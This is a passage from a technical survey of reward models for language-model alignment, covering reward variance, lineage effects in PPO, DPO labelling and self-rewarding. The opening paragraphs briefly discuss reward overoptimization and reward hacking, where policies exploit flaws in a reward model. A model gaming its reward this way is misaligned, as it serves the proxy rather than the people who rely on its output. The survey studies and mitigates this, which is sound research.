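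Rafailov and colleagues later found that DPO-trained policies also overoptimize, even before the end of the first pass over the data, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that the problem comes with preference-based training in general. Gao and colleagues saw similar overoptimization in policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, but policy size may matter more under methods such as DPO. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites evidence that a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimizes less than a 1-billion-parameter one with these methods.

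*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. It derives a link between a reward model's accuracy and the flatness of the point where training settles, meaning how little the objective changes when the policy's parameters shift slightly. The paper adds a training term that favours flat regions and reports that the resulting policies won more comparisons judged by a GPT model. On this view, a benchmark can't fully determine in advance how accurate a reward model will be during training, because that depends partly on how the optimizer changes the policy.

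### Reward variance

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still fail to train the policy well. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO learn from differences between the scores of the policy's own answers. If those differences are tiny, the policy hardly changes.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analysed this effect. They define the reward variance for a policy $\pi$ and a prompt $x$ as

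$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the variance of the scores, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers sampled independently from the policy. Answers that the policy almost never gives contribute almost nothing, unless their scores are extreme. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't determine the variance, which can grow or shrink while the order stays the same.

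Multiplying every score by ten would multiply the variance by a hundred, so developers normally put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. This doesn't always help. Suppose a policy gives two equally likely answers to a cooking question and two to a legal question, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cookery, better | 1.00 | 1.01 |
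| Cookery, worse | −1.00 | 0.99 |
| Legal, better | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| Legal, worse | −1.00 | −1.01 |

Both models order both pairs correctly. Their scores also have the same average, 0, and almost the same overall spread, so rescaling one model's scores to match the other's spread would barely change them. But nearly all of Model B's spread is between the two questions, which doesn't help train the policy because the policy can't choose which question to answer. Within each question, the reward variance is 1 for Model A and 0.0001 for Model B.

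The effect on training follows from the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update. If every answer has its own adjustable number $\theta_y$, which determines its probability, the gradient of the average reward is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar{r}(x)\big)$$

where $\bar{r}(x)$ is the policy's average score on the prompt. For the better cookery answer this is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 under Model A and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 under Model B. Without a drift penalty, the policy would take 100 times as long to reach any given level of quality with Model B.

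Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) usually rescales the scores separately for each prompt, which would make these two models equivalent. The rescaling would also magnify any errors that an imperfect reward model makes in the small gaps between scores.

### Three theorems about training speed

Razin and colleagues' first theorem puts a floor under training time. Let $\bar{V}$ be the reward variance for the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the average reward on any prompt by a chosen amount is at least

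$$\frac{C}{\bar{V}^{1/3}}$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the increase, the drift penalty, the maximum answer length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. This applies to the ground-truth reward as well as to the reward model's own score. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer.

The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient shrinks towards zero as the reward variance does. A small initial gradient alone wouldn't rule out rapid progress later, because the gradient might grow quickly once the policy began to move. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives, which control how fast the gradient can grow, shrink too, so the policy stays in a flat region for a long time.

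The second theorem concerns two reward models used to train the same starting policy. One is perfectly accurate but gives the policy's likely answers such similar rewards that training can take arbitrarily long. The other ranks one very good answer first but gets almost every other pair of answers wrong. With 100 possible answers, its accuracy would be at most 2%, yet it improves the policy quickly if the policy already gives the good answer fairly often. The full version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't determine how fast a policy will improve.

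The third theorem shows that no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Suppose there are two excellent answers, and two reward models that each give a high score to a different one of them and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes gives the first answer but almost never the second will learn quickly from the reward model that favors the first answer and hardly at all from the other. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes gives the second answer but almost never the first. This can happen even when the two policies start with the same average quality.

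These proofs simplify real training. The second and third theorems use tabular policies, in which every answer to every prompt has its own adjustable number. A real language model shares its parameters across all answers, so an update to one answer's probability also changes others. All three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, while in practice developers estimate the gradient from a few sampled answers. The first theorem covers ordinary language models, but its constant includes the network's sensitivity, which could in principle grow during training and offset the effect of a low variance.

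Low reward variance guarantees slow training, but high variance doesn't guarantee fast training or better answers. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, proves part of the converse, that under a basic policy-gradient method the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the reward variance there. This improvement is in the reward used for training, so answers can still get worse if the reward model scores them far apart but in the wrong order.

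### Experiments on reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, against reward models built to differ in variance and accuracy. ArmoRM served as the ground truth. They trained five of the reward models on 33,135 preference pairs each, with between 0% and 100% of the pairs sampled from the policy and the rest taken from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by dividing the ground-truth scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which kept the answers to each prompt in the right order. They put all the scores on a common scale and trained the policy with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that needs less compute than PPO.

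| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Ground truth, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

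The shrunken model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the ground-truth reward faster than training on the ground truth did. But with longer training on an imperfect model, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached the same quality with less drift from the starting policy.

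Razin and colleagues then measured how well each property of the six reward models predicted the improvement after one epoch. They repeated the test with a smaller policy and changed one part of the set-up at a time. The table gives Pearson correlations, and its last column uses an average of reward variance and accuracy on both kinds of answer.

| Set-up | Variance and gain in the reward model's score | Variance and gain in ground truth | Accuracy on the policy's answers and gain in ground truth | Variance plus accuracy and gain in ground truth |
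|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different ground truth | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different rescaling | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Reward variance predicted well how fast the reward model's own score would rise, as the theory implies. It predicted real improvement much less well in every set-up except the first. Variance and accuracy together usually predicted real improvement far better, but not when the reward models had similar variances, as they did after fine-tuning on UltraFeedback.

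The experiment used only six reward models, and the artificial one strongly influences the results. Among the five ordinary models in the first set-up, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation above 0.99, calculated from the table, and ranked the models in the same order. The experiment shows that an accurate reward model can train a policy poorly if its reward variance is low. It does not show that variance is much more informative than accuracy on the policy's own answers for ordinary reward models.

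Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers, which come from other models, was the worst predictor of real improvement, with a correlation of −0.51 in the first set-up. The ordinary reward model that scored highest on those answers scored lowest on the policy's own. This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that testing on the policy's answers brought no consistent advantage. The results may differ because the two studies varied their reward models in different ways. Wen and colleagues flipped labels at random, which probably lowers accuracy on every kind of answer and so shows up on any test set. Razin and colleagues varied the source of the training answers, which made some reward models good at judging the policy's answers and others good at judging other models' answers.

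The paper's last experiment used four public reward models and six starting policies. The table gives the gain in ground-truth reward, with the reward models ordered from highest to lowest RewardBench score (90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4).

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
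| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model depended on the policy, as the third theorem allows. For Llama-3.2-1B, the best one scored 16 points below the leader on RewardBench. But the leader was best for four of the six policies, including the three larger ones, although its margin on the last of these was within the variation between runs. The ranking predicted the results fairly well here, probably because the four reward models' scores were so far apart.

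High reward variance doesn't guarantee a larger gain in ground-truth reward. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own score. When the policy was Llama-3.2-3B, that score rose by 0.870, compared with 0.418 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, but the ground-truth reward rose less under RM-Gemma-2B. Its accuracy on the policy's answers was 67%, compared with 76% for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B.

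### Attempts to raise the variance

Scaling up all the scores widens the gaps between them, but it also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient. Razin and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends as before. They suggest training reward models to leave wider gaps between chosen and rejected answers, but how best to do so remains an open question.

*ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to the rewards to raise their variance, and reports faster training and better results. The noise contains no information about which answer is better, so any benefit must come from how it affects the optimizer.

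Developers can also choose prompts on which the policy's answers differ more. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes methods that drop prompts the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, or that sample prompts in proportion to their reward variance.

More variance isn't always better, however. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that when a long answer receives a single reward at the end, a large variance in that reward passes to the update for every token, or piece of text, in the answer. This can make PPO less stable, especially early in training.

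### What carries over to preference labels

Razin and colleagues proved their theorems for policy-gradient training. For best-of-N, they show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, whatever its variance, because best-of-N keeps only the highest-scoring response. They leave methods such as DPO to future work, so the claims about DPO below are inferences from how its labels work.

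DPO uses only the order within a pair, so Models A and B in the cookery and legal example would produce identical preference pairs and, apart from random variation, identical policies. Low variance alone is therefore no reason to reject a reward model used only to order pairs. Small gaps between scores can still be a warning sign in a learned reward model, since a small error is enough to reverse the order.

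Independent noise causes fewer wrong DPO labels than you would expect from the reward model's accuracy on random pairs, at least when the developer pairs the highest-scoring of 16 answers with the lowest. These two answers are usually far apart in quality. Under the normal noise model, a reward model with 75% accuracy on random pairs of the policy's answers would order about 99% of these extreme pairs correctly, and one with 60% accuracy would order about 79% correctly.

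Systematic errors, by contrast, become more common in the labels. The chosen answer is the one the reward model scores highest out of 16, so it is more likely than a random answer to be one that the reward model overrates. If 1% of a policy's answers have a flaw that makes the reward model score them above all others, one of these flawed answers will be chosen for about 15% of prompts. DPO then trains the policy towards the flaw. If the developer samples fresh answers from the new policy for another round, the flaw will appear more often among the candidates.

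How well a reward model works for DPO also depends on the starting policy, but here the policy affects the reward model's labelling accuracy rather than the training speed. The reward models in the third theorem give the same score to every answer except one. If the policy never produces that answer, all its candidates tie, and the reward model can't label them. A less extreme reward model could have similar trouble with a policy whose answers are all much alike, so the accuracy that matters for DPO labelling is accuracy on the pairs the developer will build.

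## Reward models built on a different model from the policy

A reward model from a leaderboard can be external to a developer's policy because it starts from another base model, was trained on other preference data, or comes from another developer. It may be external in only some of these ways. Skywork trained Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B on its own data, but started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If another team uses it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reward model and the policy start from the same model. Reward models from different developers may also share training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B was trained on Skywork's 80,000 pairs, with an added GPT-4o label for how much better each chosen answer was.

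### Seventeen PPO runs

Malik and colleagues tested whether these differences matter by running PPO with 17 reward models they had trained. Every run started from the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which also generated the answers for their best-of-16 test. The training prompts came from the Tulu 3 preference data. They measured each policy by its average score on nine tasks and reported the best checkpoint from each run. The policy scored 54.1 before PPO.

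The table lists the reward models by their RewardBench 2 score. "Tulu" stands for the preference pairs judged by GPT-4o and "Skywork" for those selected from existing datasets. The learning rates are in millionths.

| Starting model | Preference data | Learning rate, passes | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 3, 1 | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
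| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 3, 1 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 3, 1 | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | Both | 1, 2 | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 3, 1 | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 3, 2 | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 3, 1 | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | Both | 1, 1 | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 3, 1 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
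| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 1, 2 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 1, 3 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 3, 1 | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 20, 1 | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 20, 3 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu (control) | 20, 1 | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu (control) | 1, 1 | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu (control) | 3, 1 | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

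Excluding the controls, nine reward models came from the policy's lineage and had Tulu prompts in their training data. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The three reward models based on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores, but their policies scored only 54.5 to 56.4. The two reward models trained only on Skywork's data led to policy scores of 57.0 and 58.5.

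PPO with the top-ranked reward model improved the policy by 0.4 points, while PPO with the reward model that scored 55.5 on the benchmark improved it by 6.6. The best of the three deliberately poor controls, at 41.4, also trained a better policy than the top-ranked model. These results come from the best checkpoints, so the policy that gained 0.4 points may have declined later in the run.

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result, calculated from the table, is 0.72. Without the three controls, it is −0.72. The ranking could therefore identify very poor reward models, but among the rest, higher-ranked models tended to produce worse PPO results with this policy.

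RewardBench 2 is not unusual in this. Malik and colleagues scored the same reward models on four other benchmark measures, which give these group averages:

| Measure | Tulu lineage and prompts (9) | Llama Instruct (3) | Skywork data only (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 60.6 | 71.4 | 66.5 |
| RewardBench | 79.9 | 88.9 | 87.7 |
| RM-Bench | 67.3 | 70.6 | 66.7 |
| PPE, correctness | 60.1 | 64.2 | 59.4 |
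| PPE, human preference | 62.1 | 63.4 | 61.1 |
| Policy after PPO | 60.1 | 55.6 | 57.8 |

The Llama-based group has the highest average on every benchmark but the lowest PPO result. The reward models trained only on Skywork's data are a less clear case, because they scored slightly below the Tulu group on three of the five benchmarks.

### How strong the evidence for lineage is

Some of the runs differ only in the reward model's starting model. With both datasets, one pass and the same learning rate, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT led to a score of 60.4, while starting from Llama Instruct led to 54.5 and 55.8. With Tulu data alone, the scores were 59.5 and 60.3 for Tulu 3 8B SFT and 56.4 for Llama Instruct. Starting from Llama Instruct therefore lowered the score by about 3 to 6 points. Changing only the data had a smaller effect, as Skywork data alone led to 58.5, 1 to 2 points lower than Tulu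 data alone.

The gap between the Llama-based and Tulu-based reward models is unlikely to be due to chance. If lineage made no difference, the three Llama-based runs would be the lowest three of the twelve only once in 220. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but several of the reward models share a recipe.

It is less clear that lineage is the cause. All the runs used the same policy, so the results could reflect either a mismatch with that policy or a general weakness of Llama-based reward models under PPO. Repeating the comparison with Llama Instruct as the policy would settle this. If lineage matters, reward models based on Llama Instruct should then beat Tulu-based ones.

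The two lineages are also closely related. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their post-training. These runs didn't test whether a reward model from a more distant family would do even worse. Malik and colleagues used only reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer, the component that splits text into the pieces a model processes, because mixing tokenizers in PPO is complicated to implement. This excluded their reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the best of which scored 73.3 on RewardBench 2. All 17 reward models also came from a single laboratory, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about other developers' models.

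Another possible cause is the drift penalty, which restrains the policy less when a reward model's scores are larger. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with the penalty reduced from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained. This makes it less likely that the penalty was restraining the policy too much. But if the policies were overoptimizing, a stronger penalty would have been a more useful check.

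In the best-of-16 test, the three Llama-based reward models were the best of all 17 at picking answers. Those answers came from the same Tulu model that PPO started from, so the reward models could evidently judge the starting policy's answers, and the problem arose during training. PPO may have moved the policy towards answers on which their scores were misleading. Or the reward variance may have been low, which slows training even when the ranking is right. Measuring the spread of each reward model's scores on Tulu's answers would test the second explanation.

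Before any policy training, the picks of the two reward models trained only on Skywork's data averaged 49.2 and 50.0, below those of eight of the nine reward models in the Tulu group. A developer who ran a best-of-16 trial, which takes little compute, might therefore have noticed that the data was unsuitable. But a developer who followed the trial's results would have chosen the Llama-based models and rejected the reward model whose picks averaged 48.0, which went on to train a policy that scored 60.2.

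### Reward models prefer their own family's answers

One possible explanation for the drop is that reward models favour text like that of the model they started from. Malik and colleagues tested this by having reward models score eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Raw scores from different reward models aren't comparable, so they converted the scores to ranks for each prompt and averaged the ranks. They then compared how reward models with different starting models ranked the same answers, which doesn't require knowing which answers were better.

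Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu's answers higher than Llama-based and Qwen-based ones did, and those two families likewise ranked their own base models' answers higher than the others did. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it held among reward models trained on the same data. The training data also affected the rankings, as reward models trained on the Tulu data, which include answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, ranked Tulu's answers higher than those trained on Skywork's data did.

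LLM judges don't all behave this way. After controlling statistically for answer quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models from their own families. Llama and Mistral judges did not, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models' sensitivity to a language model's style could partly explain why PPO works better with a reward model from the policy's lineage. It proposes measuring this sensitivity by checking whether a reward model gives higher scores to answers that are more typical of one language model compared with others.

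The effect on PPO is not obvious, however. Suppose a Llama-based reward model adds half a point to any answer that reads like Llama's. PPO compares the policy's answers with one another, so the bonus cancels out unless some of them read more like Llama's than others. In that case it would pull a Tulu policy towards Llama's style, while a Tulu-based reward model would tend to keep the policy near its starting point. That could contribute to the drop, but it doesn't explain why sounding more like Llama should lower scores on the nine tasks. The preference for Llama-like answers is also small, and it didn't stop the Llama-based reward models from choosing well among Tulu's answers.

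A family preference is a more direct problem when a developer labels answers from several models, because the same half-point bonus would go to only some of the candidates and could decide which one is labeled as chosen.

### Ready-made reward models with other policies

No study appears to have directly replicated the lineage result with matched reward models. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide the nearest evidence in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. They used PPO to train four finished chat models with several ready-made reward models, including ones from lineages with different tokenizers, and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks. The table shows the change from each policy's starting score.

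| Reward model | Starting model | InternLM3-8B policy | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy | Qwen2.5-32B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward-7B | InternLM2 7B | +1.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | InternLM2 20B | +1.6 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | Gemma 2 27B | +1.9 | +2.1 | +2.9 | +2.2 |

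The reward models differ in size, and most also differ in training data, so the rows are not a controlled comparison. The two Skywork models were trained on the same data, and one of them, Skywork-Reward-8B, starts from the same model as the Llama policy. The other, which is based on Gemma, still did better with that policy by 0.2 points, which suggests that a shared starting model is not a large advantage. The Gemma-based model led by 0.4 to 0.8 points with the other three policies, so sharing a starting model may have helped Skywork-Reward-8B by a few tenths of a point. With a single run per cell, a difference that small could easily be due to chance, and it is far below the 3 to 6 points in the Tulu experiment.

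The effect of a reward model depends on the policy more than the averages show. InternLM2-Reward-7B raised the InternLM policy's coding score by 4.2 points, but it lowered the two Qwen policies' coding scores by 6.4 and 3.4 points and the Llama policy's by 11.5. The Llama policy's average still rose because its score on general chat tasks went up by 9.8 points.

Dou and colleagues also trained their own reward model, POLAR-7B, which starts from InternLM2.5 and compares each answer with a reference answer. PPO with POLAR-7B improved all four policies by 6 to 9 points, and the Llama policy gained the most. Fine-tuning three of the policies directly on the reference answers changed their averages by only −0.3 to 1.3 points, so the references alone don't account for the gains. The developers reported these figures for their own method, but the results show that PPO can work well with a reward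 model from an unrelated family, at least when the reward model can compare answers with a reference.

### External labels for DPO

The tests so far concern PPO. For DPO, the labels have often come from outside the policy's lineage, with good results. In the paper with the 17 PPO runs, for example, Ai2's DPO model scored 60.3 on the nine tasks, and only two of the PPO runs did better. The DPO model started from the same policy and was trained directly on the Tulu preference data, which was labelled by GPT-4o and contained mostly answers from outside the lineage. The reward models from the Tulu lineage had also been trained on GPT-4o's judgements, so they were related to the policy but reflected an outside model's preferences.

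The DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues allows a rough comparison of lineages, because the policy was always Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B is built on that same model, yet its labels did not improve the policy. Labels from InternLM2-7B-Reward, which belongs to an unrelated family, did improve it, but those from the 20B model in the same InternLM series did no better than Skywork's. Lineage was evidently not the deciding factor, though the Arena scores were too uncertain to show a small effect.

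A reward model's lineage may matter less for DPO than for PPO. DPO uses only the order of the scores, so unusual score sizes and low variance do no harm by themselves. The chosen answer is usually the best-of-N winner among the starting policy's answers, and the Llama-based reward models picked better winners from Tulu's answers than any of the Tulu-based ones did. This suggests they would have been good DPO labellers for the same policy with which they failed under PPO, but Malik and colleagues didn't run DPO with them.

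*Apertus* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative. The team chose a reward model built on Llama, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, for its high benchmark rank and used it to score answers to about 380,000 prompts. Ten answers per prompt came from Apertus and most of the rest from Llama and Qwen models. For each prompt, the team selected one answer that scored above all ten of Apertus's own and another that scored below the 20th percentile of those ten.

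The team used the pairs for DPO in comparison runs, but trained the released models with quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO). This method replaces each score $r(x,y)$ with the share of the policy's own reference answers $y_1,\dots,y_{10}$ that score no higher:

$$R_q(x,y) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x,y_j) \le r(x,y)\big]$$

An answer that scores at least as high as eight of the ten answers it is compared with gets 0.8, whether the reward model's scores run from 0 to 1 or from −30 to 30. This removes any mismatch in the size of the scores and leaves only mistakes in their order. DPO and QRPO gave similar results for the 8B model, but QRPO did better for the 70B model.

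A family preference could also matter in this recipe, because a Llama-based reward model scored Llama's answers against Qwen's. The report's main evaluations compare the finished models with other developers' models, so they show that the pipeline produced usable models but not how much the labels contributed. The team reasoned that ready-made reward models don't reflect the values of a particular population, so it did not use the reward model for politically or morally contested prompts.

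For the next version, the team switched from a reward model to LLM judges. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a large Qwen3 model first scored answers from 24 language models to build a fixed set of about 246,000 pairs. For online DPO, in which the policy writes fresh answers throughout training, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B scored 8 or 12 answers per prompt, and the team paired the highest with the lowest. Although the judges came from a different developer and base model than the policy, the preference stage still brought broad gains, with the average on the team's development benchmarks rising from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8B model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the 70B model. These gains may be somewhat overstated because the team also used the benchmarks to guide its decisions.

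A side experiment with the 8B model compared fixed and fresh pairs on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions. Training on the fixed pairs left the score almost unchanged (80.2% before, 80.0% after), while online DPO, which used the fresh pairs, raised it to 86.1%. Reinforcement learning with programs that check the instructions reached 85.8%. Both judges were Qwen models, so the judge's family can't explain the difference between the fixed and fresh pairs. The source of the answers may explain it, although the two methods also differed in the size of the judge and in other settings. When the team applied online DPO directly to the 70B model, the answers became short and brittle. Training on the fixed pairs before online DPO solved this.

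### Copying the recipe instead of the model

Malik and colleagues advise developers who use PPO to "take the recipe" of a top-ranked reward model and apply it to their own model. In their table, the top-ranked reward model started from Llama Instruct and was trained on the Skywork and Tulu data in one pass. Applying the same recipe to Tulu 3 8B SFT lowered the benchmark score from 72.6 to 68.0 but raised the trained policy's score from 54.5 to 60.4. The recipe includes the prompts, which should resemble those used to train the policy. In these experiments, adding the Tulu data to Skywork's was enough to bring PPO results back to about 60.

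The same training recipe produces different reward models on different base models, so a developer who copies a recipe still has to test the result. The Skywork team trained a series of reward models on the same curated data, but the 8-billion-parameter version based on Llama 3.1 scores almost 6 points higher on RewardBench 2 than the one based on Qwen3. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on different base models show lasting differences in the values they favour, even with identical data and training settings.

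Retraining a reward model on the policy's own base model also requires the preference data, and Skywork released its leading model without it. For a commercial LLM judge, outsiders have no recipe to follow. Even with the data, the developer must pay for training, an expense that downloading a reward model avoids. That expense is easiest to justify for PPO, where reward models built on a different model from the policy did badly. For DPO labelling, the published recipes give less reason to avoid a ready-made reward model only because it was built on a different model.

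## Models that label their own preference data

To label preference data without an outside reward model, a developer can train a reward model on only the preference pairs the project already has, use the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy, or prompt the policy to judge its own answers. Papers differ in what they call an "internal reward model". Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use the term only for the reward model trained on the project's own pairs. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, use it for the implicit reward and the self-judging policy.

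### How each source produces a label

With all three sources, the policy first writes several answers to a prompt. The scoring is what differs.

To build a reward model from the project's own data, the developer trains the policy's starting model on the existing preference pairs. Chen and colleagues did this with a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model and 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The policy, Zephyr 7B, came from the same starting model and dataset. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, so the reward model and the policy both reflected an outside model's preferences from the start.

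The implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, needs no further training. The developer only has to calculate an answer's probability under the DPO-trained policy and under its reference model.

| Answer | Log-probability under the policy | Log-probability under the reference model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40 | −46 | 0.6 |
| B | −30 | −31 | 0.1 |

Answer A becomes the chosen answer because DPO raised its probability more than B's, and the implicit reward measures that increase. The policy is still about 22,000 times as likely to write B.

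*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) defines self-reward differently, as the answer's log-probability under the current policy, without subtracting its log-probability under a reference model. B scores higher by this measure, so two scores from the same policy can label the same pair in opposite ways. Short answers also have an advantage, because each extra word lowers an answer's total probability.

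In self-judging, the developer shows the policy one of its own answers with grading instructions, and the policy writes a short justification and a score. In a widely used version, the policy awards up to five points, the first for relevance and the last for expert quality. If all the answers to a prompt get the same score, the prompt gives no preference pair. Zhou and colleagues sampled four answers to each of 4,000 prompts and lost about 9% of the prompts to ties with one version of Mistral 7B and 23% with another.

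### Implicit rewards against trained reward models

Chen and colleagues developed DICE, a method that scores answers with the implicit reward. It starts from a policy already trained with DPO and repeats the usual cycle, in which the policy samples answers (16 per prompt), the highest scorer is paired with the lowest, and the policy is trained on the pairs with DPO. DICE also subtracts a small penalty from the implicit reward for every character in an answer and mixes some of the original preference pairs into the new ones.

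The penalty counters the plain implicit reward's bias towards long answers. In the first round, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues set the penalty to bring this difference close to zero.

They then compared three labellers on 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers, using GPT-4o's preferences as the standard. The maintainers of OpenRLHF, an open training library, had trained the external reward model on 555,000 preferences.

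| Labeller | Agreement with GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the project's own 60,000 pairs | 62.4 |
| External reward model trained on 555,000 preferences | 65.6 |
| Implicit reward | 69.8 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the lead over the external model could be due to chance. The comparison also favours the implicit reward, because the 500 pairs came from DICE's dataset, which pairs the answers that the implicit reward scored highest and lowest out of 16. If two reward models had independent, normally distributed errors and each ordered 75% of random pairs correctly, the model used to select the pairs in this way would order about 99% of them correctly, and the other about 92%.

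This test measured only the labels, because Chen and colleagues trained no policy with either of the other two labellers. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared policies trained on labels from a conventional reward model and from an implicit reward. They trained a conventional reward model and a DPO policy on UltraFeedback, both starting from Gemma 2B, then used each to label pairs for two more rounds of DPO. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests on which a GPT-4 model compares the policy's answers with another model's. After the first DPO training, the policy won 10.1% of comparisons, adjusted for length. The two further rounds raised this to 13.9% with the conventional reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward.

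DICE's additions probably explain much of the difference between the two papers. Without the length penalty and the original pairs, one round of DICE raised Zephyr's win rate from 12.7% to only 13.3%. With the penalty, the win rate reached 18.9%. Lin and colleagues also labelled answers to new prompts, whereas DICE reused prompts from UltraFeedback.

### How many rounds the gains last

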